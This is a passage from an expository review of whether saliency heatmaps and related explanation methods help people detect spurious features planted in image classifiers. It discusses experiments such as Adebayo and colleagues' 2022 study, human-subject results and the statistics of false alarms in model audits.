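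An auditor might well find heat on an empty corner odd, but would still have to work out what was missing from it. The clue also depends on the feature always being in the same place, and may depend on which class the map is for. If Bacha and George's map was for "cow", the network's wrong answer, Grad-CAM's ReLU would have removed any trace of a square that counted towards "sheep".

### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

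Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the most thorough test of this problem in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray (the "bone age" task), grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, and name a dog's breed. To make a model learn a spurious feature, they added one of three features to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag only to the "pre-puberty" class.

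They checked each model with a spurious score. Write $f(x)$ for the model's answer to image $x$, $x_s$ for the same image with feature $s$ added, and $j$ for the class that had the feature in training. Then

$$\text{spurious score} = P\left( f(x_s) = j \mid f(x) \neq j \right)$$

Suppose a model places 160 untagged X-rays in age groups other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag changes its answer to "pre-puberty" for 144 of them, its spurious score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the features, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three features and every class.

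These thresholds leave out models that depend on a feature moderately, such as one whose answer changes for 40% of the images. The maps might be less clear for such a model. The score also can't replace a heatmap in an audit, because someone has to know the feature to add it.

### Three ways to compare the maps

The researchers tested four kinds of heatmap: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared maps using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity used in the earlier tests on scrambled networks. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

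| Measure | Map | Compared with | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Spurious model, image with the feature | An ideal map, with heat only on the feature | The map shows the feature that the model uses |
| Cause for concern | Spurious model, image without the feature | Normal model, image without the feature | The spurious model's map looks normal, so it gives no warning |
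| False alarm | Normal model, image with the feature | Spurious model, image with the feature | The normal model's map looks like a spurious model's |

A good method would score high on known-signal detection and low on the other two. These are the results for the tag in the bone-age task:

| Measure | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.81 |
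| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 |

SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored about the same as the plain gradient. These three methods and guided backpropagation all highlighted the tag fairly well when it was in the image and the model used it, and guided backpropagation was the best of the four. But on images without the tag, guided backpropagation produced very similar maps for the spurious and normal models, so an auditor would have had little chance of noticing a difference.

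The plain gradient's 0.37 is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reveals an unknown tag, but by their own rule of thumb, 0.37 means that the two models' maps were only weakly similar. The maps of two normal models trained from different random weights might differ just as much. Comparing such pairs would show how much of the difference comes from the tag. In any case, an auditor usually has only one model and can't compare its maps with those of a normal counterpart.

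Comparing the false-alarm score with the cause-for-concern score shows the tag's effect, because both measure how similar a spurious model's maps are to a normal model's, the first on images with the tag and the second on images without it. Only the spurious model relies on the tag, so adding it should make the maps less similar. With the plain gradient, adding the tag instead raised the similarity from 0.37 to 0.51, so the normal model's maps must have highlighted the tag too.

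### Why a model that ignores the tag can still get a hot tag

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal models' maps with the ideal map for a spurious model. If heat on the tag were good evidence that a model relies on it, the normal models would score far lower than the spurious ones.

| Task | Plain gradient, spurious model | Plain gradient, normal model | Guided backpropagation, spurious model | Guided backpropagation, normal model |
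|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The differences are small. For plain gradients on dogs, the normal models' maps matched the ideal slightly better than the spurious models' did. An auditor who saw heat on the tag would therefore learn little about whether the model relied on it.

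One likely cause is the tag's sharp edges. White letters on a dark X-ray have some of the sharpest edges in the image, and gradient maps and guided backpropagation can show edges even when a network has learned nothing.

Some of the false alarms may also reflect a real effect of the tag. The tag rarely changes a normal model's answer to the planted class, but it may still change the score a little. If little else in the image affects the score, rescaling the map can make that small effect show up as a hot region. The normal models had also never seen the tag in training, so they could not have learned to ignore it.

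The design of *Feature salience* (2026) could separate these explanations. It uses 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one training set, a translucent watermark is on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helps predict the label. In another, it is on half of each, so it is common but doesn't help predict the label. A third set has no watermarks. The paper concludes that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is, not on how informative it is for the task. If so, unfamiliarity does not fully explain the false alarms.

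### The blurred background

All four methods were poor at revealing the blur. On the bone-age task, known-signal detection was 0.21 with the plain gradient and 0.13 with guided backpropagation, and no method scored above 0.35 on any of the three tasks. So even when the image had a blurred background and the model relied on the blur, the maps looked little like the ideal one.

Edges may also explain this result. Blurring the background removes its edges, so the sharp edges that remain belong to the hand or the dog. A map that favours edges will highlight the part of the image that the spurious model relies on least. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) does more to ensure that a model uses the planted feature, by reassigning some labels so that the original features predict them less well. According to Adebayo and colleagues, it also found these methods ineffective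 for features that people can't readily see.

(The exact scores for the blur are uncertain. An appendix table in the 2022 paper gives 0.70 for the plain gradient and 0.92 for guided backpropagation on the bone-age blur model, under a label that seems to mean the same comparison. The paper's conclusions follow the low figures.)

Besides heatmaps, the researchers tested TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user chooses. The user collects images that show the concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag. TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates these images from others, then measures whether moving in that direction raises the score for a class.

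TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but was less reliable at detecting the blur. It also gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for spurious and normal models were too similar to reveal the problem. TCAV can therefore be used to test for a suspected spurious feature, but is unlikely to reveal one that nobody suspected.

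### Participants who knew and participants who didn't

Adebayo and colleagues then tested whether people could detect the spurious models. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine learning model before. As in the group's 2020 study, participants looked at a dog-breed classifier's predictions and rated the classifier from 1 to 5, this time on how likely they were to recommend it for deployment.

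The researchers told a randomly chosen group of participants about possible spurious features and kept the rest blinded. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction, or no explanation. The table gives median ratings, with an asterisk for results the paper reports as statistically significant.

| Explanation | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, told | Spurious model, blinded | Spurious model, told |
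|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without an explanation, blinded participants gave both models a median rating of 4, so they did not suspect the spurious model from its predictions alone. With SmoothGrad, the spurious model's median fell to 3. Adebayo and colleagues call the methods ineffective because participants did not conclusively reject the model, and a rating of 3 is not a rejection.

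"Insufficient" describes the SmoothGrad result better than "ineffective." The drop was significant, and the normal model's median stayed at 4. Moving people from "probably fine" to "unsure" could be enough to start an investigation when an engineer uses heatmaps to decide which models need a closer look, but it isn't enough when heatmaps are the last check before deployment.

The drop is also weaker evidence of detection than it looks, because the significance tests compare each explanation with no explanation, separately for each model. A direct test of detection would measure whether the explanation lowered ratings of the spurious model more than ratings of the normal one. The influential training images, for example, lowered both medians to 3, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the two models apart.

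Medians on a five-point scale are also coarse. The told participants who saw no explanation gave the spurious model a 4 and the normal one a 3, when the normal model should have scored higher. A one-point difference can therefore arise even in a group with very little information, so the one-point difference for SmoothGrad calls for some caution too. Participants gave reasons for their ratings, so counting those who named the planted feature would have provided better evidence, as it did in the study of wolves and snow.

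Telling people about possible spurious features did not help them use the heatmaps. The spurious model's median with SmoothGrad was 3 for both groups, and among participants who had been told, this was not significantly different from the median of 4 without an explanation. Only TCAV lowered the median to 2. The SmoothGrad result is surprising because its maps do highlight a visible tag. Perhaps people who knew what to look for still couldn't tell whether heat on the tag was a warning or a false alarm. TCAV gives a score for the named feature, which leaves less to interpret.

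In the 2020 study, people using SmoothGrad had rejected the spurious model more firmly without being told what to look for. This may be because the planted features were whole backgrounds, which may be easier to notice. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between participants who were told what to look for and those who were not since 2022.

### Would Grad-CAM have done better?

Neither the three measures nor the participant study included Grad-CAM, but the basic difficulty still applies to it. In Bacha and George's sheep example, a Grad-CAM map misses an absent feature, and with any method the viewer must still recognize that a hospital tag is medically irrelevant.

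The false alarms may not carry over to Grad-CAM so directly. Grad-CAM doesn't draw fine edges, and its maps changed when researchers randomized the network's weights. In networks like ResNet-50, Grad-CAM matches CAM, so heat on the tag means that those cells of the feature maps added to the class score. But the amount might be too small to affect the classifier's answer, so heat on the tag could still mislead.

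Grad-CAM might do better on the blurred background, which is large and separate from the object, like the snow behind the wolves. A map that highlighted the whole background would at least make an auditor suspect it. But the auditor might blame the scenery instead of the blur, and replacing one sharp background with another wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner did include Grad-CAM in a similar test in *Right for the Wrong Reason* (2023). They trained ResNet-50 networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They planted one of three features in up to 100% of the positive training images: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area at the bottom. They measured the share of the feature's pixels that were among the hottest 10% of the map. They also checked whether the map changed when adding the feature changed the network's answer.

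Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did poorly. SHAP did best among the methods that work on an ordinary network. It was very good at finding the tag but struggled with the bright lines, probably because it scores whole patches and a long line doesn't fit inside one the way a small tag does. Attri-Net, a network designed to be interpretable, gave the most balanced results. In the paper's example with bright lines, only Attri-Net highlighted them in a way people could understand.

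Guided backpropagation highlighted the planted features about equally whether or not the training data had contained them, which agrees with the false alarms in the 2022 study. However, Sun and colleagues scored only images where adding the feature changed the network's answer. If they applied that rule to the networks trained on clean data too, the finding is weaker, because the feature did influence those answers and some highlighting of it would have been correct.

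An auditor who doesn't know what to look for may also take a well-concentrated map as a good sign and see no reason to investigate. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) describes networks that had such class activation maps but still depended strongly on the background.

### What a program can read in the maps

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) responded to the 2022 study by asking whether the maps contain information that people miss about a spurious feature. They replaced the human viewer with a second classifier that labels each heatmap as coming from a spurious model or a normal one.

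They first showed that the earlier measures can be hard to interpret. They made "ideal" heatmaps, which highlight a planted stripe if the model uses it and the object if not, and compared them with heatmaps of noise. On known-signal detection, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the other two measures, both scored at least 0.990. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so SSIM probably depends heavily on how researchers scale the maps. The published values of 0.37 or 0.51 are therefore more useful for comparing methods within one study than as absolute scores.

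The new score is easier to read. Write $P$ for the distribution of heatmaps from normal models and $Q$ for the distribution from spurious ones. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest average loss that the second classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

$$\ell_{\min} = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P, Q)$$

Without a map, there is one bit of uncertainty about which of two equally likely kinds of model is being used. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ measures how much of that uncertainty the map removes on average. It is 0 if both kinds of model produce the same maps equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same map. Real classifiers rarely reach this minimum, so Cardozo and colleagues use the second classifier's accuracy as the score, where 50% is equivalent to guessing.

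The planted features were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each feature, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models to recognize shapes in artificial pictures, then made heatmaps with integrated gradients. They trained the second classifier on the heatmaps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on those from the remaining 30 of each. The columns for unrelated images show its accuracy on heatmaps of pictures that didn't contain the feature and belonged to classes that had never had it.

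| Planted feature | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

On 3dshapes, the second classifier could identify a spurious model almost perfectly from the heatmap of an image unrelated to the planted feature. In a simpler test on dSprites, even the artificial ideal heatmaps did no better than chance on unrelated images, because they highlight the object whether or not the model is spurious. The real heatmaps of spurious and normal models must therefore differ in some other way.

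Cardozo and colleagues note that these maps show no obvious sign that a person could use. Learning a shortcut may change how a network processes every image, for example because the network no longer needs to learn one of the shapes as thoroughly. That could leave small differences throughout the map, or change its overall strength, which a viewer wouldn't see after the software rescales the map.

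This is a good test of whether the maps contain information, but we can learn little from it about whether people can use them, because the study had no human participants. The second classifier was also trained on 140 models labeled with the right answer, half of which relied on the feature it was looking for. An auditor looking for an unknown feature lacks this advantage, because someone must already know the feature to build such a training set.

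A useful detector would have to learn from models that rely on squares and stripes, then recognize one that relies on something else, such as a hospital tag. It would also have to work on photographs, which vary far more than these pictures. The results don't contradict the human study, because the title's claim that some explanations "may be effective" is true for a trained program under these conditions, while Adebayo and colleagues' participants had to judge an unfamiliar fault by eye.

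### Searching more than one image

Later methods combine many heatmaps to make unsuspected features easier to find. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into meaningful segments, such as "grass" or "face", and records the average heat in each one. A table of these averages shows which kinds of segment tend to be hot across the dataset. The paper reports that this revealed spurious features present in only a small fraction of images, including some that hardly affected accuracy.

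That helps with rare features, because nobody has to find the right image by luck. But the feature needs its own segment. Adebayo and colleagues tried several segmentation programs on their images. The programs isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) proposes a method, OSCAR, that doesn't need a person to recognize the feature. OSCAR divides every image into regions, ranks them by heat, and combines the rankings over the dataset. It compares the rankings for three models: the one under audit, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute, such as a patient's sex. If the audited model ranks the regions more like the attribute model than the balanced model does, those regions may contain a shortcut. OSCAR could work even when the cue is too subtle for people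 to see, but someone has to suspect the attribute and have labels for it.

Bacha and George search the training images instead, since a spurious feature must have been there for the network to learn it. Write $g_{\text{train}}$ and $g_{\text{test}}$ for the gradients of the loss on a training image and a test image with respect to the network's weights. Their similarity is

$$S = \frac{g_{\text{train}} \cdot g_{\text{test}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}} \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{test}} \rVert}$$

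A high $S$ means that learning from the training image would also reduce the loss on the test image. The method finds the training images with the highest $S$ and shows how each of their pixels affects it in a heatmap. For the sheep that the network mistook for a cow, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the heatmap highlighted the square.

The auditor therefore sees the feature even though the test image lacks it, and doesn't have to guess in advance what it is. Bacha and George also found that the square received more heat as they added it to more of the training images and the network relied on it more. But a red square is about as easy to recognize as a spurious feature can be, and they didn't test whether people would notice a subtler one. Unlike the automated search for attributes in words, the method also needs the training data, which an outside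 auditor may not have.

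## How far can the human studies be generalised?

The experiments on planted biases are part of a larger literature on whether heatmaps improve people's performance. Romy Müller's 2024 review, *How explainable AI affects human performance*, covers 68 such studies from 52 publications. It included studies that showed people real heatmaps from a real deep network that worked on images, compared the maps with something else, and measured performance, such as accuracy or agreement with the network. Müller excluded studies that only asked people how much they trusted a network or which map they preferred. The review set no minimum quality standard, and only 53% of the studies reported a statistical analysis.

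Of the 68 studies, 47 compared heatmaps with no heatmaps. The maps helped in at least one respect in 26 of them, did harm in 14 and made no difference in 33. (These add up to more than 47 because a study with several conditions or measures can count more than once.)

The results depended heavily on the task. In 37 studies, people judged the AI, for example by predicting its answers. In 27, they judged the image, as a doctor does when looking for a tumour with the AI's help. Four studies included both. Heatmaps helped more often in tasks about the AI, mostly when its prediction was wrong. In tasks about the image, they helped only when the prediction was right.

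Auditing is a task about the AI, so this is partly encouraging for auditors. But an auditor who works with the same biased collection the classifier learned from will mostly see maps of correct predictions, where benefits were rare. Müller does cite one study in which maps helped developers realise that a model can be faulty even when it classifies images correctly.

### Ten studies of biases and other faults

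Müller classes ten of the 68 studies as tests of how well people find biases or other faults in a model, and considers the evidence for heatmaps most consistent in this group. The review's table includes comparisons between heatmaps and no heatmaps for nine of the ten. Eight of the nine found a benefit, three found a negative effect and five found no effect. These counts overlap because some studies found more than one kind of result.

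The eight benefits come from only five groups of researchers. One comes from the LIME study with the wolves and the snow. Two come from the dog-breed studies by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, although the 2020 study had no group without maps. Another two come from the wolf task by Colin and colleagues and a 2023 experiment by Fel and colleagues. These last two papers share several authors and use a similar series of three tasks.

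The evidence for the remaining three benefits comes from interviews with developers or from studies of how they work. Developers reported that heatmaps helped them to guess which features a model used and to test those guesses. Some stopped looking for other faults once a few examples had suggested one. It was also not always clear whether a fault affected the whole dataset or what to do about it. These studies are the closest to real audits, but they can't show how many faults the developers missed.

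### Who took part

At least 42 of the 68 studies used laypeople, mostly from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and another 11 didn't describe their participants. Five used people with a technical background, six used experts in the subject of the images, and four used AI experts. The people who approve a model for use in a hospital or a car will usually know more about the data than crowd workers do, have more time and be able to run further tests, but they may also be under pressure to approve it. It's hard to say whether they would do better or worse than crowd workers with a heatmap.

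Researchers have studied doctors more than any other experts, but usually as users of a model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The review rates only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, and the most rigorous of these tested 118 people who weren't medical experts.

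Two studies of melanoma diagnosis differ on whether an AI's explanations of its predictions help clinicians. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, the AI's predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and explanations brought no significant further gain. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7%. Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Because results vary this much among doctors doing one kind of task, we can't confidently predict how experts would do at a different task, such as deciding whether a model is fit for use.

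Experience may reduce people's reliance on a faulty AI without removing it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI but no heatmaps. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. But *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found no significant difference in accuracy between radiographers and students, although the radiographers did slightly better throughout and everyone used personal devices instead of clinical screens.

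### Planted biases and single models

In 16 of the 68 studies, the researchers manipulated the model or the data to produce a bias. This gives them a right answer to score people against, but they can only plant a feature they have thought of, and they tend to choose ones that are easy to see. They also tend to make the model depend strongly on the feature, so that the right answer is clear. A real model may depend weakly on several features, some as hard to see as traces of image compression.

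Participants may also already know the standard example, a wolf classifier that had learned to detect snow. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) described it in the instructions to people who were asked to remove spurious concepts from models that explain their predictions with concepts instead of heatmaps. That is reasonable in a study of model repair, but those participants weren't blinded. A better test of discovery would use a bias that researchers found by accident and then confirmed. For example, researchers could take the horse classifier that relied on a source tag and show its heatmaps to people who had never heard of it.

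How easily people can interpret a heatmap also depends on the kind of image. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues asked people to classify photographs from only the parts that a heatmap had marked as most important. The parts chosen by Grad-CAM were easy to interpret for indoor scenes and landscapes but not for single objects. The pattern was reversed for XRAI, a method that marks connected regions. This is another reason to doubt that Grad-CAM's success with snow carries over to spurious features that are single objects.

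Most experiments on bias also tested very few models. The two wolf experiments each had one biased classifier, and the experiment with faces had two. Suppose that $N$ people each judge the same $M$ models, with and without heatmaps. Write $\tau$ for how much the benefit of heatmaps varies between models and $\sigma$ for how much it varies between people, both as standard deviations. The standard error of the average benefit is then roughly

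$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}}$$

If $\tau$ is 20 percentage points and $\sigma$ is 30, an experiment with one model and 50 people has a standard error of about 20 points. Recruiting 5,000 people would leave it at about 20, while using 16 models with the original 50 people would reduce it to under 7. The usual significance tests omit the $\tau$ term, so they only show whether the result would hold for other people judging the same model. Cardozo and colleagues showed that training more models is feasible, at least for small networks.

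### What to compare the maps with

About three in ten of the studies in Müller's review did not include a condition without maps for comparison. Some compared people's performance with random guessing instead, which is a weak test because people can often beat chance without any explanation. The checklist in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends including a group that sees no explanations and, in studies that compare methods, another that sees uninformative ones, such as random explanations.

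The second group matters because a new method may satisfy people more than no explanation does, without telling them anything useful. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will raise satisfaction with an AI compared with no explanation.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested this with written explanations. Participants had to judge how large a model's error was, given either no text, a text written for that prediction, or one written for a different prediction.

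| Text shown | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Written for this prediction | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Written for another prediction | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. The matching text significantly raised confidence compared with no text. The mismatched text raised it by nearly as much, but that increase fell just short of significance. Everyone also saw numerical scores for each feature's importance, so the text may have added little.

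Researchers could run the same test with heatmaps by showing some people a spurious model's predictions with maps from a normal model. If those people became just as suspicious as people who saw the spurious model's own maps, the suspicion couldn't have come from what the maps revealed about the model. Colin, Nguyen and their colleagues used maps of conspicuous objects as controls, which serve a similar purpose, but such controls are rare in this literature.

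### When trust, ability and mathematical scores disagree

Studies may reach different conclusions about the same method depending on whether they measure trust, performance or the mathematical properties of a map. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) measured all three. The study randomly assigned 166 graduates in information and communication technology to see maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. (The number is 168 in the paper's description of the sample.) In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs from one ImageNet class with maps for a ResNet-50 network. They estimated the network's accuracy on that class, then predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly. At the end, they rated their trust in the network.

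| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the network (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Mathematical metrics on which it scored best | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Trust ratings for Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation didn't differ significantly, so a study that relied on them would have found the three methods equally good. People estimated accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with either of the other methods. On single photographs, Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME but not guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation did best on most of the mathematical metrics, however.

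Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may suit audits where faithfulness matters most. This advice is doubtful because the method failed the test with randomized weights. One of the metrics on which it scored best measures how far the class score falls when the heatmap's hottest pixels are turned black. Guided backpropagation marks edges, and blacking out edges would probably make a photograph harder for any network to classify.

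Grad-CAM's lead among the participants may not come from better information either. Its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's lay over a faint one and guided backpropagation's had no photograph behind them, although the original was always shown above. The study also had no group without maps. A ResNet-50 classifies about three-quarters of ImageNet's validation images correctly. If the photographs in the study were typical, someone who answered "correct" every time would have been wrong about a quarter of the time, less often than the people who used Grad-CAM.

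### Seeing many explanations in a row

Most of these experiments are short, but a reviewer may look at hundreds of explanations, and the first few could influence how they judge the rest. Some developers also ask people to correct a model's explanations and then retrain the model on the corrections, so early impressions could affect the retrained model. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (2026), tested for such order effects in two experiments with 713 people.

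Participants saw blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly marked what had led a classifier to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could choose which boxes were wrong. In the first experiment, every participant saw 40 boxes, 60% of which were right. One group saw most of the wrong boxes in the first half, another in the second half, and a third saw them evenly spread.

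People who saw the errors early agreed slightly less with wrong boxes on difficult photographs. Their answers overlapped with the wrong box by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups. But trust ratings were nearly the same in all three groups, averaging between 3.06 and 3.13 on a seven-point scale. In the second experiment, participants did two sessions and believed the researchers had updated the classifier in between. The classifier's accuracy in the first session had no significant effect on how much they agreed with it in the second, and at most a tiny effect on the quality of their corrections.

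This is reassuring for methods that ask people to correct explanations, but most people can find a face even in a blurred picture. A reviewer who sees a patch of grass highlighted has to decide whether the grass should matter, and a first impression could influence that decision more. The fact that the developers stopped searching after finding one apparent fault suggests that it sometimes does.

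### Older networks

About three-quarters of the studies in Müller's review used a version of ResNet, VGG or Inception, which are all convolutional networks, and 57% used Grad-CAM. Kuturin and colleagues tested Grad-CAM variants on a transformer-based detector and found that they marked the important regions no better than a random map. People who learned to use Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet might therefore be misled by similar-looking maps of a newer model.

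Researchers are adapting the maps to newer networks. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) maps how much each token, a patch of the image, influences a vision transformer. It then ranks ImageNet photographs by a spurious-correlation score, using boxes people have drawn around the objects. The ranking could help a reviewer choose which photographs to inspect first, but it doesn't show whether people judge the model correctly after inspecting them.

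Two recent human studies of vision-language models tested whether heatmaps highlight what people expect them to, but not whether people can recognize a biased model. Bilgiç and colleagues recruited 200 people from 21 countries and showed each of them 31 heatmaps made from text prompts. The participants had to work out which object each map was for without knowing the prompt. Schneider asked people to mark the relevant regions of seven artworks and then to rank maps from seven methods.

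### How many flagged models would be spurious?

Even a study with the right participants and networks would need to show participants normal models as well as spurious ones. Suppose a reviewer inspects heatmaps from 1,000 models, of which 100 are spurious, and flags 80% of the spurious models and 50% of the normal ones.

| | Spurious | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 450 | 530 |
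| Passed | 20 | 450 | 470 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 530 flagged models, about 15%, are spurious. In general, if a share $p$ of the models are spurious, and the reviewer flags a share $h$ of the spurious ones and a share $f$ of the normal ones, then

$$P(\text{spurious} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1 - p)\,f}$$

A study that shows people only spurious models can measure $h$ but not $f$. In the example, it would find that reviewers caught 80% of the spurious models. But if they also flagged 80% of normal models, 10% of the flagged models would be spurious, the same share as before the review, so a flag would give no information about whether a model was spurious. If they flagged only 5% of normal models, 64% of the flagged models would be spurious. Both wolf experiments had this limitation because neither included a normal classifier.

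Including normal models in equal numbers would solve that problem but could still give too favourable an impression. With the same reviewer, 62% of the flagged models would then be spurious, about four times the share in the example. Researchers therefore need to report $h$ and $f$ separately, so that readers can apply them to their own value of $p$. Rodrigues and colleagues did include a fair model, but their participants chose between two models, which doesn't show how often people would reject a fair model on its own.

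Two findings suggest that $f$ is substantial. In the tests with planted hospital tags, normal models' maps often highlighted the tag too. Müller also describes a 2023 experiment by Achtibat and colleagues, in which people had to say whether a classifier relied on an artefact in the data. Heatmaps helped them recognize when it did, but were less helpful when it did not.

The importance of false alarms depends on what happens to a flagged model. If an engineer then tests it with edited images, the reviewer in the example has nearly halved the number of models to test while still flagging 80 of the 100 spurious ones. If flagged models are simply rejected, half of the normal models are lost.

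In the example, at least half of the flagged models would be spurious only if $f$ were below about 9%. To establish this with 95% confidence, researchers would have to show people at least 33 normal models and get no false alarms. The 2020 experiment with dog breeds and the one with faces each had one normal or fair model.
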